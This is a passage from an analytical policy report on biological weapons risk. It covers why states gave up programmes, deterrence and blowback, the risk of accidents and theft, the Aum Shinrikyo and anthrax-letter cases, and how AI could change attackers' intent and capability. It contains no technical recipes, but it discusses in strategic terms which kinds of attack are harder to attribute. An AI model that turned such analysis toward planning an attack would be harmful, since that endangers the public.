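The count may also miss some programmes. Carus warns that there is no generally accepted list and little detailed information about most of the programmes he found. Yassif, Korol and Kane cite evidence that several states have programmes today. The count also does not show why governments gave up their programmes, and fear of punishment is only one possible reason.

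### Other reasons for restraint

The weapons may have had little military value. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the American programme lasted 27 years yet produced only a small arsenal of bombs. The Soviet programme ran for about 60 years and turned known agents into weapons, but by her account it spent its last two decades failing to engineer new ones. Living agents are fragile and hard to control, and the weather affects how they spread. A general with plenty of missiles and artillery would gain little from adding them. If that is why states gave up these weapons, B was so small that p hardly mattered.

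Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, doubts that this is the whole explanation. Some analysts consider biological weapons potent and easy to obtain, and Bentley argues that if those analysts are even partly right, something else must have stopped states from using them. She thinks it was a taboo. People find the deliberate spread of disease disgusting, shun anyone who does it, and treat it as far graver than other kinds of warfare.

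Her argument is a little hasty, because fear of retaliation could also stop a state from using an effective weapon. As many as 23 countries also started programmes despite the taboo. But Hitler's ban is hard to explain by deterrence. He kept it while Germany was losing the war and he had less and less to fear from further punishment, even though his scientists kept warning that the Allies were working on such weapons. His reasons don't seem to have been much like the calculation in the inequality.

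Treaty law probably did less on its own to hold states back. Yassif, Korol and Kane describe a Biological Weapons Convention with no means of verifying compliance, a budget of $1.5 million a year and three full-time staff. If most countries had given up their programmes by the time they joined, the treaty may largely have formalised decisions they had already made. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly continued its programme.

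The ban may also have hindered programmes by forcing them into secrecy, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds is bad for the science. When managers isolate a project's teams from each other, people can't share what they have learned, and problems go unnoticed until late.

These explanations overlap too much for the historical record to separate them. Disgust makes other countries more willing to punish an attacker, secrecy makes the weapons less effective, and ineffective weapons are easy to renounce. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also believe that most states capable of making biological weapons have chosen not to, and they attribute this to the condemnation that using them would bring, the risk of blowback, or both. They don't mention military retaliation in that passage, which suggests that it may explain less than the word "deterrence" implies.

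The mix of reasons matters because AI wouldn't affect all of them equally. If states held back mainly because the weapons were unreliable, better design tools could remove that reason, but they might change very little if states held back out of disgust. Fear of exposure could grow or shrink, depending on whether investigators or attackers make better use of AI.

### Different policies for states and for everyone else

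Yassif, Korol and Kane, like RAND, think governments should treat the two kinds of attacker differently. They would limit what non-state actors can do by controlling access to materials, equipment and expertise, but would try to influence what states want. For states, they propose more openness about biological research, so that rivals don't start programmes out of mistaken fear, along with better attribution and an agreed way to hold violators to account.

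This division is sensible but imprecise. Iraq had money, equipment and foreign help, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley it still failed to make effective weapons, partly because it lacked people with the right expertise. A shortage of expertise can therefore restrain a weaker state as well as a terrorist group, and AI that supplied the missing expertise would remove some of that restraint. Incentives may also not restrain everyone inside a government. Yassif, Korol and Kane acknowledge that a bureaucracy can push a weapons programme forward even when political leaders haven't made it a goal.

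It might be easiest to persuade states not to acquire the most contagious agents. The philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal consider future pathogens engineered to be extremely lethal and transmissible and to evade immunity. A state that released one in a distant enemy country would probably end up infecting its own citizens and leaders. Curran and Eyal argue that other governments know this and wouldn't believe a threat to release it, so the weapon would be useless even as a deterrent. A country would have no reason to acquire one just because a rival had. Owning one would bring only the risk of accident or theft, and they suggest that bodies such as the World Health Organization should explain this to every government.

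In the inequality, K is larger than B for a weapon like this, so an attack would leave the attacker worse off even if p were zero. Blowback is a more reliable restraint than punishment because it doesn't depend on anyone identifying the attacker. It doesn't apply to non-contagious agents such as anthrax.

Curran and Eyal admit several exceptions. A state with a very good vaccine could protect its own people. If the vaccine saved 97% of the population, they think losing the other 3% would still deter most governments, though perhaps not one facing genocide. A better vaccine would weaken deterrence further. Rich countries, islands and regimes able to enforce a very long shutdown might also expect to suffer less than their enemies.

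Leaders could also try to make the threat believable by cultivating a reputation for recklessness, although that would take years of behaviour that harmed their own interests. Or they could set up a mechanism to release the pathogen automatically if an enemy attacked, but a false alarm could then kill their own people. If they kept the power to stop the release, rivals would expect them to use it.

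The claim that these weapons can't deter is less convincing than the claim that using them would be foolish. Nuclear deterrence also relies on threats that would be disastrous to carry out, and governments take those threats seriously, partly because a country about to be destroyed has little left to lose. A threat to release a pathogen could work the same way. AI might weaken the restraint on using a pathogen by helping a government design a vaccine alongside it. But the government would still have to vaccinate its whole population without anyone abroad noticing, and Curran and Eyal doubt any state could do that.

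### Whether defences can deter

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks relying on deterrence by denial would be a mistake. Good defences would require rapid detection, a health system that could cope with a long emergency, quick production of drugs and vaccines, competent coordination and a cooperative public. She argues that COVID-19 showed how far the United States was from having these, and that the government can't provide all of them by itself. Unlike missile defence, which the defence department handles, a vaccination campaign can fail because people refuse the vaccine.

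She also thinks the policy could backfire. If a government boasts of defences it doesn't have, its enemies may see the weakness and start a programme to exploit it. If it builds large defences, especially military ones, other countries may mistake them for preparations to attack. This worry is reasonable given the mistakes American intelligence made about Germany and Iraq.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather persuade governments that biological weapons are too hard to make. She calls this dissuasion and treats it as an alternative to denial, though both aim to convince an attacker that the effort will fail. Dissuasion depends on the message remaining true. Her view that chatbots can't pass on hands-on skill fits the novices' results in the Active Site trial, but it is less reassuring about state scientists, who already have many of those skills. Governments may also be harder to convince when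 AI companies warn that their models could help make biological weapons.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues agree with her that American defences are poor but conclude nearly the opposite, that the country should build better ones. In the invented example, defences that halved the attacker's gain would lower the threshold for p from 8% to 3%. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider punishment and denial insufficient, partly because attacks can be covert, attribution can be slow or contested, and some governments are willing to run large risks.

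Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider the threat of punishment insufficient but still useful. They count attribution, along with detection, response and recovery, among the ways to deter states. Once the United States can trace an attack, they want it to advertise that ability. Lewis suggests demonstrating some of the ability and keeping the rest secret, so that an attacker can't work out which attacks would escape notice. The Belfer team's doubts about punishment are strongest for attackers who can stay hidden or have little to lose. They are weaker for a government with a lot to lose, since even a modest chance of exposure may stop it.

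Who runs the defences may also matter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wanted a civilian agency in charge because other countries would be suspicious of anything the Pentagon ran. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the Pentagon now leads the American effort to deter biological attacks.

Resilience can also weaken a state's restraint, as Curran and Eyal noticed in the case of vaccines. A country that could protect its whole population within weeks would be a less tempting target, but it would also have less blowback to fear from a pathogen of its own. If its enemies had no such protection, it would still gain as much from an attack. That gain would fall too if every country had the best defences, which is a reason to share them widely.

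## How state programmes could still cause a catastrophe

Threats of punishment restrain a government only if its leaders have something to lose and control what happens to the weapon. Leaders facing defeat may have little to lose, and an accident or theft can lead to the release of a pathogen that no leader decided to use. These dangers depend partly on how many governments have weapons programmes and what kinds of agents they work on.

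### Which countries have programmes

The State Department's annual review of other governments' compliance with arms control treaties (2025) and the U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026) concentrate on the same four countries. The threat assessment often discusses chemical and biological weapons together.

| Country | State Department, covering 2024 | U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 |
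|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, which it took over from the Soviet Union | Probably able to produce and use traditional agents; still developing new chemical and biological capabilities |
| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s | Probably able to produce and use traditional agents; still pursuing highly infectious or contagious ones |
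| Iran | Has not given up its intention to research agents for offensive purposes | The same judgement, for the period before the American and Israeli campaign of early 2026 |
| China | Had a programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s and may not have eliminated it; recent toxin research raises concern | Probably able to produce and use traditional agents |

State chemical and biological programmes seem to put most of their effort into fairly small weapons. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, most states with such programmes have developed them for purposes such as targeted killings and special military operations, although some have recently pursued or expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities. Poisons made to kill individuals won't start a pandemic, but North Korea's interest in contagious agents is more worrying, as is Russia's renovation of a military institute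 at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons.

The US State Department thinks China is probably capable of using publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, but it doesn't claim that China is doing so.

These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and American intelligence has been badly wrong about such programmes before. Russia makes accusations of its own. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* reports that in May 2026 a Russian ambassador accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check either side's claims. Tristan Volpe, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, thinks a verifiable agreement would be very hard to reach because civilian and military biotechnology overlap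 so much and look so alike.

Iran shows how hard it is to tell a state weapons programme from civilian research. The State Department believes Iran could redirect legitimate health research to making lethal agents if its leaders asked, but doesn't know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. The department defines a state programme as an effort that a country's leaders have approved, so the same laboratory could count as part of a weapons programme or as a civilian institute, depending on an order that outsiders may never see.

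### When leaders might choose to use the weapon

R, the harm from punishment in the deterrence inequality, can be very small for leaders who expect to lose power anyway. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects Russia to keep to the norm against large-scale use of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons "absent a significant shift in its conflict with Kyiv", which leaves room for the case where Russia's leaders expect to lose power. Russia already uses chemicals on a smaller scale, in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022.

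There is some evidence against this route. Hitler kept his ban while Germany was losing. In 1945 Japanese officers planned a biological attack on the American west coast, but according to postwar accounts the army's chief of staff, Yoshijirō Umezu, vetoed it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but there may be a general reason for such restraint. A doomed leader still needs officers to carry out the order, and many of them will expect to survive the war and could face trial for what they did.

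Japan had shown much less restraint in China, where it had less to fear. Its army spread plague, cholera and other diseases among Chinese civilians, mostly between 1940 and 1942. Unit 731, the secret organisation at the centre of the programme, also killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. A plague outbreak the army started in the port of Ningbo in 1940 killed about a hundred people. Estimates of deaths from the whole campaign range from thousands to several hundred thousand. The toll is uncertain because records are poor and wartime China also had natural epidemics.

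China had no comparable weapon and was already fighting a full-scale war, so R was low from the start. It stayed low even after Japan's defeat, because the United States gave the leaders of Unit 731 immunity in exchange for their data, and only the Soviet Union tried a few of the people involved, in 1949. The attacks also harmed Japan's own troops. A captured Japanese soldier told American interrogators that more than 1,700 of them had died in one operation, mostly of cholera. The only well-documented case of large-scale biological warfare by a modern state was therefore an attack by a government that was not yet losing, on a country that couldn't retaliate effectively. That is a reason to worry about attacks on weak countries or on a government's own rebellious population, as well as about desperate leaders.

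A government that believes it can deny responsibility for an attack expects p, the chance that it will be identified and punished, to be low. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that states with programmes are developing capabilities that would make attacks harder to detect, treat or attribute. Investigators may not be ready for such attacks. In *Advancing Thinking on Evidence for Biological Event Investigations*, Warmbrod (2025) considers biological attribution underdeveloped and finds that it lacks even a conceptual framework.

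An attacker that wants to hide its role might choose a more dangerous agent. A contagious disease that resembles a natural outbreak is easier to deny than a cloud of anthrax, but much harder to contain. A catastrophe would probably require the attacker to underestimate K, the harm from blowback, for example by trusting a vaccine too much. AI could make that mistake more likely if its plans are as over-optimistic as those of Mythos 5.1, because few people inside a secret programme may be able or willing to object.

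### A deterrent for states without nuclear arms

Some governments might want a biological weapon without intending to use it. The inequality includes B, the gain from an attack, but omits the gain from owning the weapon, which would matter more to these governments. A state without nuclear arms might hope that the threat of an epidemic would deter a stronger enemy from invading. North Korea had biological weapons capabilities decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, although that doesn't show what it wanted them for.

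Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It later told UN inspectors that commanders had advance authority to launch them if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad, but it had not told its enemies about this arrangement. A threat can't deter enemies who don't know about it, yet a state that announced one would be admitting that it had broken the treaty banning biological weapons, and might provoke the attack it wanted to prevent. The state would also have to store the agent and trust the people who control it, so it could take on most of the dangers of a deterrent and get few of the benefits.

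The U.S. Intelligence Community warns that countries without weapons of mass destruction may seek them if their regions become less secure or they lose faith in allies' promises. Iran is one country to watch, because strikes have devastated its nuclear infrastructure and it may look for a weapon that is easier to hide. Neither assessment shows that it has made that choice. AI could make such a weapon more attractive by supplying some of the expertise that Iraq lacked.

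### Accidents

The inequality between costs and benefits does not apply to accidents, because nobody weighs whether to cause one. Threats of punishment might make a government more careful, but they might also make it hide a leak when doctors most need to know about it.

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme and kept expanding it after joining the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on contagious diseases, including plague and smallpox. Former insiders said it went on producing smallpox for weapons after the world had eradicated the disease. The risk that these weapons would spread disease back to the Soviet Union evidently didn't stop its government from making them.

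In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 64 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and investigators found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The disease did not spread beyond the people and animals that the spores had reached.

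A contagious agent could have spread much further. In 1971, a smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, infected ten people and killed three. Some researchers suspect that it began with a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, but others dispute the evidence. The authorities stopped the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination, but they would have had no vaccine for a newly engineered virus.

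The 1977 influenza outbreak may show how far a virus can spread after a human mistake. A strain of H1N1 that had been absent for twenty years appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, killing about 700,000 people by one common estimate. Influenza normally changes a great deal over two decades, but this strain was almost genetically identical to strains from around 1950. Many scientists therefore suspected that it came from a laboratory freezer, either through an accident or a trial of a live vaccine that hadn't been weakened enough. Neither explanation has been proved, and Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that their laboratories were the source. There is also no good evidence that the virus came from a weapons programme, so the outbreak supports the claim that research can start a pandemic more than it supports any claim about state weapons.

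A state programme could cause an epidemic by accident even if its government never wanted an attack, and the cumulative risk grows for as long as the programme exists. Suppose, for illustration, that each programme had a 1 in 500 chance a year of a leak that started an epidemic. Four programmes would have about a 15% chance of causing at least one epidemic over 20 years, and eight would have about a 27% chance.

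AI could affect both how many programmes exist and how risky each one is. If it helped more governments start programmes, some of the new laboratories would have little experience of working safely with dangerous pathogens. It could also suggest many more variants for an established laboratory to make and test. The U.S. Intelligence Community warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to more unintentional releases, though it doesn't single out AI. Better design tools might sometimes reduce the danger by letting scientists test fewer candidates, but a programme trying to make a pathogen more contagious would still have to handle the pathogen it made.

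### Theft and unauthorised use

If someone steals the agent, the government that fears retaliation no longer decides whether to release it. An insider with a grievance may care very little about R or K, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The insider also avoids much of the capability problem, since the state has already done the work that a small group would struggle to do.

Political collapse makes a catastrophe from a state programme more likely. After 1991, many Soviet weapons scientists went unpaid, and collections of dangerous pathogens were poorly guarded. The United States spent heavily to secure the sites and find the scientists peaceful work. No one is known to have caused an epidemic with material from the Soviet programme, perhaps partly because of that effort.

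If AI lets a smaller team do the same work, fewer people will have access to the weapon, but each of them may know more about how to make it. If a programme keeps its designs as computer files, a thief can also copy them without having to take samples from a freezer. The thief would still need a laboratory to use the designs, so this helps a rival state or an organised group more than a lone actor.

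### How officials responded to an imagined accident

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND says participants in this series of exercises play the heads of American national security agencies and advise the president on how to respond.

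The participants' recommendations depended on their answers to a few contested questions, including whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular actors, and what should count as grounds for escalation. The last question is very hard to answer when a rival's weapons laboratory may have started a pandemic by mistake. Retaliating could turn an accident into a war, but doing nothing might lead other governments to think they can pass off an attack as an accident.

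The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whatever the origin of an outbreak. They also proposed closer monitoring of proliferation and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Those measures could help establish where a virus came from and find the other actors trying to copy it.

The exercises can't show how likely the scenario is, because RAND chose it. Girven, one of the organisers, describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are better evidence of what American officials would argue about and which capabilities they would find they lacked, but much weaker evidence of what Russian or North Korean leaders would do after a leak of their own. In the scenario, one accident could show everyone else what is possible and start a race, which is a plausible mechanism that a list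 of separate routes can miss.

### Whether an accident counts as misuse

A government that uses AI to develop a biological weapon has already misused AI, even if it never intends to release the weapon. This is the best reason to count deaths from a laboratory leak towards the states' share of misuse risk. The argument doesn't cover genuinely defensive research, but, as with Iran, outsiders may not know whether a laboratory's work was defensive.

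The choice can change the answer to the comparison. As an invented example, suppose that the expected deaths each year were 200 from deliberate state attacks, 600 from accidents in weapons programmes, 200 from the use of stolen state weapons, 1,000 from weapons that non-state actors made themselves, and 300 from accidents in civilian laboratories.

| What counts | Deaths assigned to states | All deaths counted | State share |
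|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks, with stolen weapons assigned to the thieves | 200 | 1,400 | 14% |
| Deliberate attacks, with stolen weapons assigned to the states that made them | 400 | 1,400 | 29% |
| The same, plus accidents in weapons programmes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| The same, plus accidents in civilian laboratories | 1,000 | 2,300 | 43% |

States' share of the risk rises from minor to half depending only on which events are counted. An analyst asking whether threats of retaliation work should count only deliberate state attacks, because retaliation can deter only a decision. An analyst asking how much danger would disappear if governments closed their programmes should also count accidents and thefts from those programmes.

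### If biological weapons come with nuclear war

Deliberate use may be a substantial part of the danger from states, along with accidents. Leaders have many reasons not to use a contagious weapon, but those reasons are weakest in a nuclear war. A government whose cities are already being destroyed has little further punishment to fear, and it may hardly care whether the disease spreads to its own people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, said the military intended its smallpox and plague weapons for an all-out war with the United States.

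A large biological attack could also lead to nuclear retaliation. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence and biological defence, told Congress in March 2026 that American nuclear forces must help deter "nuclear and non-nuclear strategic attacks" on the country (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). He didn't mention biological weapons there, but a pathogen that killed millions of Americans would surely count as such an attack. A government that took the threat of retaliation seriously would be most likely to release such a pathogen if it already expected a nuclear strike.

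A pandemic would be far deadlier at such a time. Hospitals and vaccine factories might be gone, and hungry, injured survivors would be crowded into shelters. The end of most air travel would slow the disease, but perhaps not enough. Together, the two disasters could kill a larger share of humanity than either would alone, so a rare deliberate release might matter more than an accident in peacetime, even though the accident is more likely.

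Suppose an accidental release had a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, while a deliberate release during a nuclear war had a 0.02% chance and would kill 100 million. The expected deaths would be 10,000 a year from accidental release and 20,000 from deliberate release. But many of the people killed by the disease during the war might otherwise have died of hunger or radiation. If half of them would have, deliberate release would add only 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same as accidental release.

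## Which non-state actors would seek mass death

Most terrorist groups, like most governments, would gain little from killing millions of people. These groups usually want a state of their own, a change of policy or the departure of a foreign army, and they need recruits, money and places to hide. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang note in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that groups with close ties to local people risk losing those people's support if they kill indiscriminately. Only a small minority of violent extremists want mass death, and their reasons affect whether anything can deter them.

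### Four kinds of motive

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) uses a thought experiment to identify the most extreme motives. Suppose everyone on Earth had a button that would end humanity. Anyone who knowingly pressed it would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die. Torres thinks this rules out states and political terrorists, because they want to change the world rather than destroy it. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they expect to outlive them.

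The button test is too strict for most of the thresholds that matter here, because someone could want to kill a million people without wanting to kill everyone. It helps to ask which people an attacker wants to survive.

| Attacker | Who should survive | What might deter them | What might stop them anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political group | Its own people and supporters | Loss of support, blowback, retaliation against its leaders, territory or sponsors | Intelligence and police work |
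| Apocalyptic group | A chosen few, usually its members | Fear that the police will interrupt the plan | Informers, early arrests, control of materials |
| Nihilistic individual | Nobody | Almost nothing | Control of materials, warnings from family or colleagues |
| Insider with a grievance | Nearly everyone, including the insider | Fear of being identified | Limits on access, monitoring of staff |

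A political group that relies on support in one country may lose none of it by killing people in another. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 9/11 without losing its core followers. A contagious disease, however, could spread to the group's own supporters, and that risk should restrain the group in much the same way as it restrains a state.

Apocalyptic groups believe that a corrupt world has to end before a better one can begin. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) calls this "cathartic utopianism" and finds versions of it in several major religions, in new cults and in some groups that expect rescue by aliens. Most believers are harmless because they are waiting for someone else to end the world, but a few are dangerous because they think they have to do it themselves.

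Many of these groups expect to survive. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone and die too. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 harmed nobody else, while Aum Shinrikyo expected its own members to live through the apocalypse. Groups that intend to survive have fewer weapons to choose from. RISE, a radical environmental group in 1970s Chicago, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so a weapon that left the Earth uninhabitable would not have served its aims.

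Nihilistic individuals don't have that limit. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity out of despair, delusion or private beliefs. They add that someone who cares only about reducing suffering might conclude that ending all human life would be a kindness. Such people are the attackers described in the deterrence inequality as having nothing to lose.

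Kallenborn and Ackerman find it somewhat reassuring that one person would struggle to carry out such an attack. A group would have a better chance, but nearly all its members would have to share the aim, and few ideologies could persuade several competent people to help end the world.

An insider with a grievance may want revenge on an employer, attention, or money for a project rather than mass death. Such a person already works with something dangerous, but usually has a job, a family and a reputation to lose, and investigators will have a fairly short list of people with access. The threat of punishment should therefore work better on an insider than on any other kind of lone attacker, at least while the insider is thinking clearly.

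### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attempt by a non-state group to cause mass death is Aum Shinrikyo's. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses that study to explain what the cult wanted and why its biological weapons failed.

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help prevent. Later he taught that they alone would survive it, and eventually that they should cause it. He seems to have made this last change after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

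The violence had already started. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and the leaders hid his death. They then killed a friend of his who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed most of the serious crimes, and each crime made it harder for them to leave. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but ordinary members who worked in its weapons facilities often didn't know what they were helping to make.

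Aum had money and some relevant training. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. But the programme worked with bacteria, and its head had little practical experience with them. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released what it made at several places in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including the members who breathed it in. One man reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

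Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful strain of either organism. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain. He adds that several later steps would probably have stopped the cult even if it had started with a harmful strain.

Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. According to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Aum's first attempt to use sarin, a nerve agent, failed in March 1994 and contaminated the attackers. An attack in the town of Matsumoto that June killed seven people. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on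 feel".

The cult's intent was extremely strong. It kept trying through years of failure, and its members seem to have had few qualms about moving from killing individuals to attacking crowds. The failures are less reassuring than they look, because Aum was badly run. It lost interest in projects quickly, and sent members to Serbia to look for an earthquake machine in the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla. A more patient group with the same money might have done better. The cult hoped for the end of the world but settled for a weapon that could not cause it, because that was the weapon it could make.

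Even Aum responded to the risk of being caught. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It didn't return to biological weapons until 1992. It also avoided buying cultures from legitimate collections, apparently because investigators could have traced the orders, and that caution may have kept it from obtaining a working agent. Arrest would have interrupted Asahara's plan even if he didn't fear death or punishment.

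Pressure from the police can also hasten an attack. In March 1995 Aum's leaders attacked the Tokyo subway partly to disrupt a large raid they expected. An earlier investigation might have prevented this. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the cult's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack.

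### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after 9/11, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A panel of the US National Research Council found in 2011 that it was impossible to establish where the spores came from using the scientific evidence alone.

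If the FBI was right, one man did what a rich cult with a dedicated team had failed to do. His job had already given him the skill, equipment and material. His case is evidence against measuring capability by the size of an organisation.

The sender of the anthrax letters seems to have intended much less harm than Aum. Some letters advised the reader to take penicillin and others named anthrax, which would be odd if the sender wanted to kill as many people as possible. Investigators suggested that Ivins hoped a scare would rescue his struggling vaccine programme. Two of the dead were postal workers and two others had no known connection to the targets, so the sender may not have expected most of the deaths.

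The sender also tried to avoid discovery by imitating the language of Islamist terrorists in the letters, presumably to mislead investigators. Someone who tries to avoid discovery has something to lose, so better attribution might deter them, but it would not deter an insider who planned to die in the attack.

A catastrophe would require one person or team to have both Aum's intent and an insider's skill. Neither case combined them, but two cases are far too few to show that the combination is rare.

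### Why the numbers may be small

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum's attack, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. More than thirty years after the attack, no terrorist is known to have killed even a hundred people with a biological weapon. About a decade after the anthrax letters, Bleek wrote that the letters and Aum's programme were the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon.

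Someone who wants to kill dozens of people has easier ways to do it than with a biological weapon. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 and finds that lone actors or small cells were behind most attacks and plots. They can get a knife or a vehicle in an afternoon, while a biological weapon might take them years and would probably fail. Even a very violent person therefore has little reason to choose one unless they want more deaths than ordinary mass murder would cause.

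Groups with extreme plans also tend to lose members or ambition. A long project gives people time to have doubts, quarrel or talk to someone outside the group. RISE's leaders scaled back their plan from killing all of humanity to attacking the area around Chicago, and the plot collapsed in 1972 when recruits went to the authorities. Aum's main successor has renounced violence, though the Japanese authorities still monitor it.

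For these reasons, Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in the near to medium term. Their conclusion doesn't extend to smaller catastrophes. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be one of the worst events in modern history but fall far short of the harm they consider.

They also discuss indirect routes that need less capability but a great deal of luck. Terrorists might stage an attack and frame a nuclear-armed state for it, hoping to start a war. Almost all the deaths would then come from state weapons, but a non-state group would have caused them, so they would be hard to classify as either state or non-state risk.

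### Why the numbers may be larger than they look

There may have been few attempts only because people don't attempt what they think is impossible. Someone who hates humanity but has never studied biology won't appear in any record of biological plots. Torres argues that Ted Kaczynski, who used bombs, would probably have pressed a button that ended industrial civilisation, and that the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school massacre with guns and bombs would plausibly have pressed one that ended humanity.

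Some evidence suggests that beliefs about feasibility affect what groups try. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that he and his colleagues had noticed biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make. According to Bleek, Asahara decided after his cult's failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

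In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the people who worry Torres the "apocalyptic residual", which he defines as those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He then imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In his scenario, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from every home, so some people would eventually have used such bombs and destroyed many cities.

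Bostrom's argument holds even if very few people would seek mass death. One in 10 million would be about 800 people worldwide, and a weapon that any of them could make at home would be enough to endanger civilisation. He points out that more destructive attacks could do so even if they were harder to carry out. The danger he has in mind is an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world economy for over a decade.

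His example also shows that the number of dangerous people grows as mass killing becomes easier, because weaker and more fleeting motives are then enough. He expects some of the bombs to come from extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who merely want to see what would happen. Few of them would spend five years learning to build a weapon, but some might build one if it took an afternoon.

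But Bostrom's argument depends on a technology this destructive and this easy existing to be discovered. He leaves open whether one does, and he doesn't estimate how many people are in the residual. Torres's button takes only a second to press, whereas making a pathogen takes months of careful work. In that time a rage may pass, a delusion may disrupt the work, or a relative may call the police. The number of people who would press the button is therefore an upper limit on the number who would try to make the weapon, and could be far higher than the actual number.

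Thousands of scientists have had the skills to attempt a biological attack over the past few decades, and hardly any are suspected of having done so. This is good evidence that the desire is rare among scientists, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because years of study and employment screen out many people who are too unstable or too angry to finish. If AI gave similar skills to people who had not gone through that screening, a larger share of them might attempt an attack.

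### How smaller wars could affect terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues, writing in August 2026, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous. They divide the danger into three factors:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate and the success rate are similar to intent and capability, but describe non-state actors as a whole. Severity is the harm that a successful attack does. They then consider how smaller wars and more capable AI could raise each factor. The table gives their judgement for the near term, then for when AI is more advanced.

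| Pathway | Higher attempt rate | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely; still unlikely later | Likely; highly likely later | Unlikely; a realistic possibility later | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | A realistic possibility; likely later | A realistic possibility; likely later | Unlikely; a realistic possibility later | Moderate |
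| AI helps groups work together | Unlikely; a realistic possibility later | Unlikely; a realistic possibility later | Unlikely; a realistic possibility later | Low |

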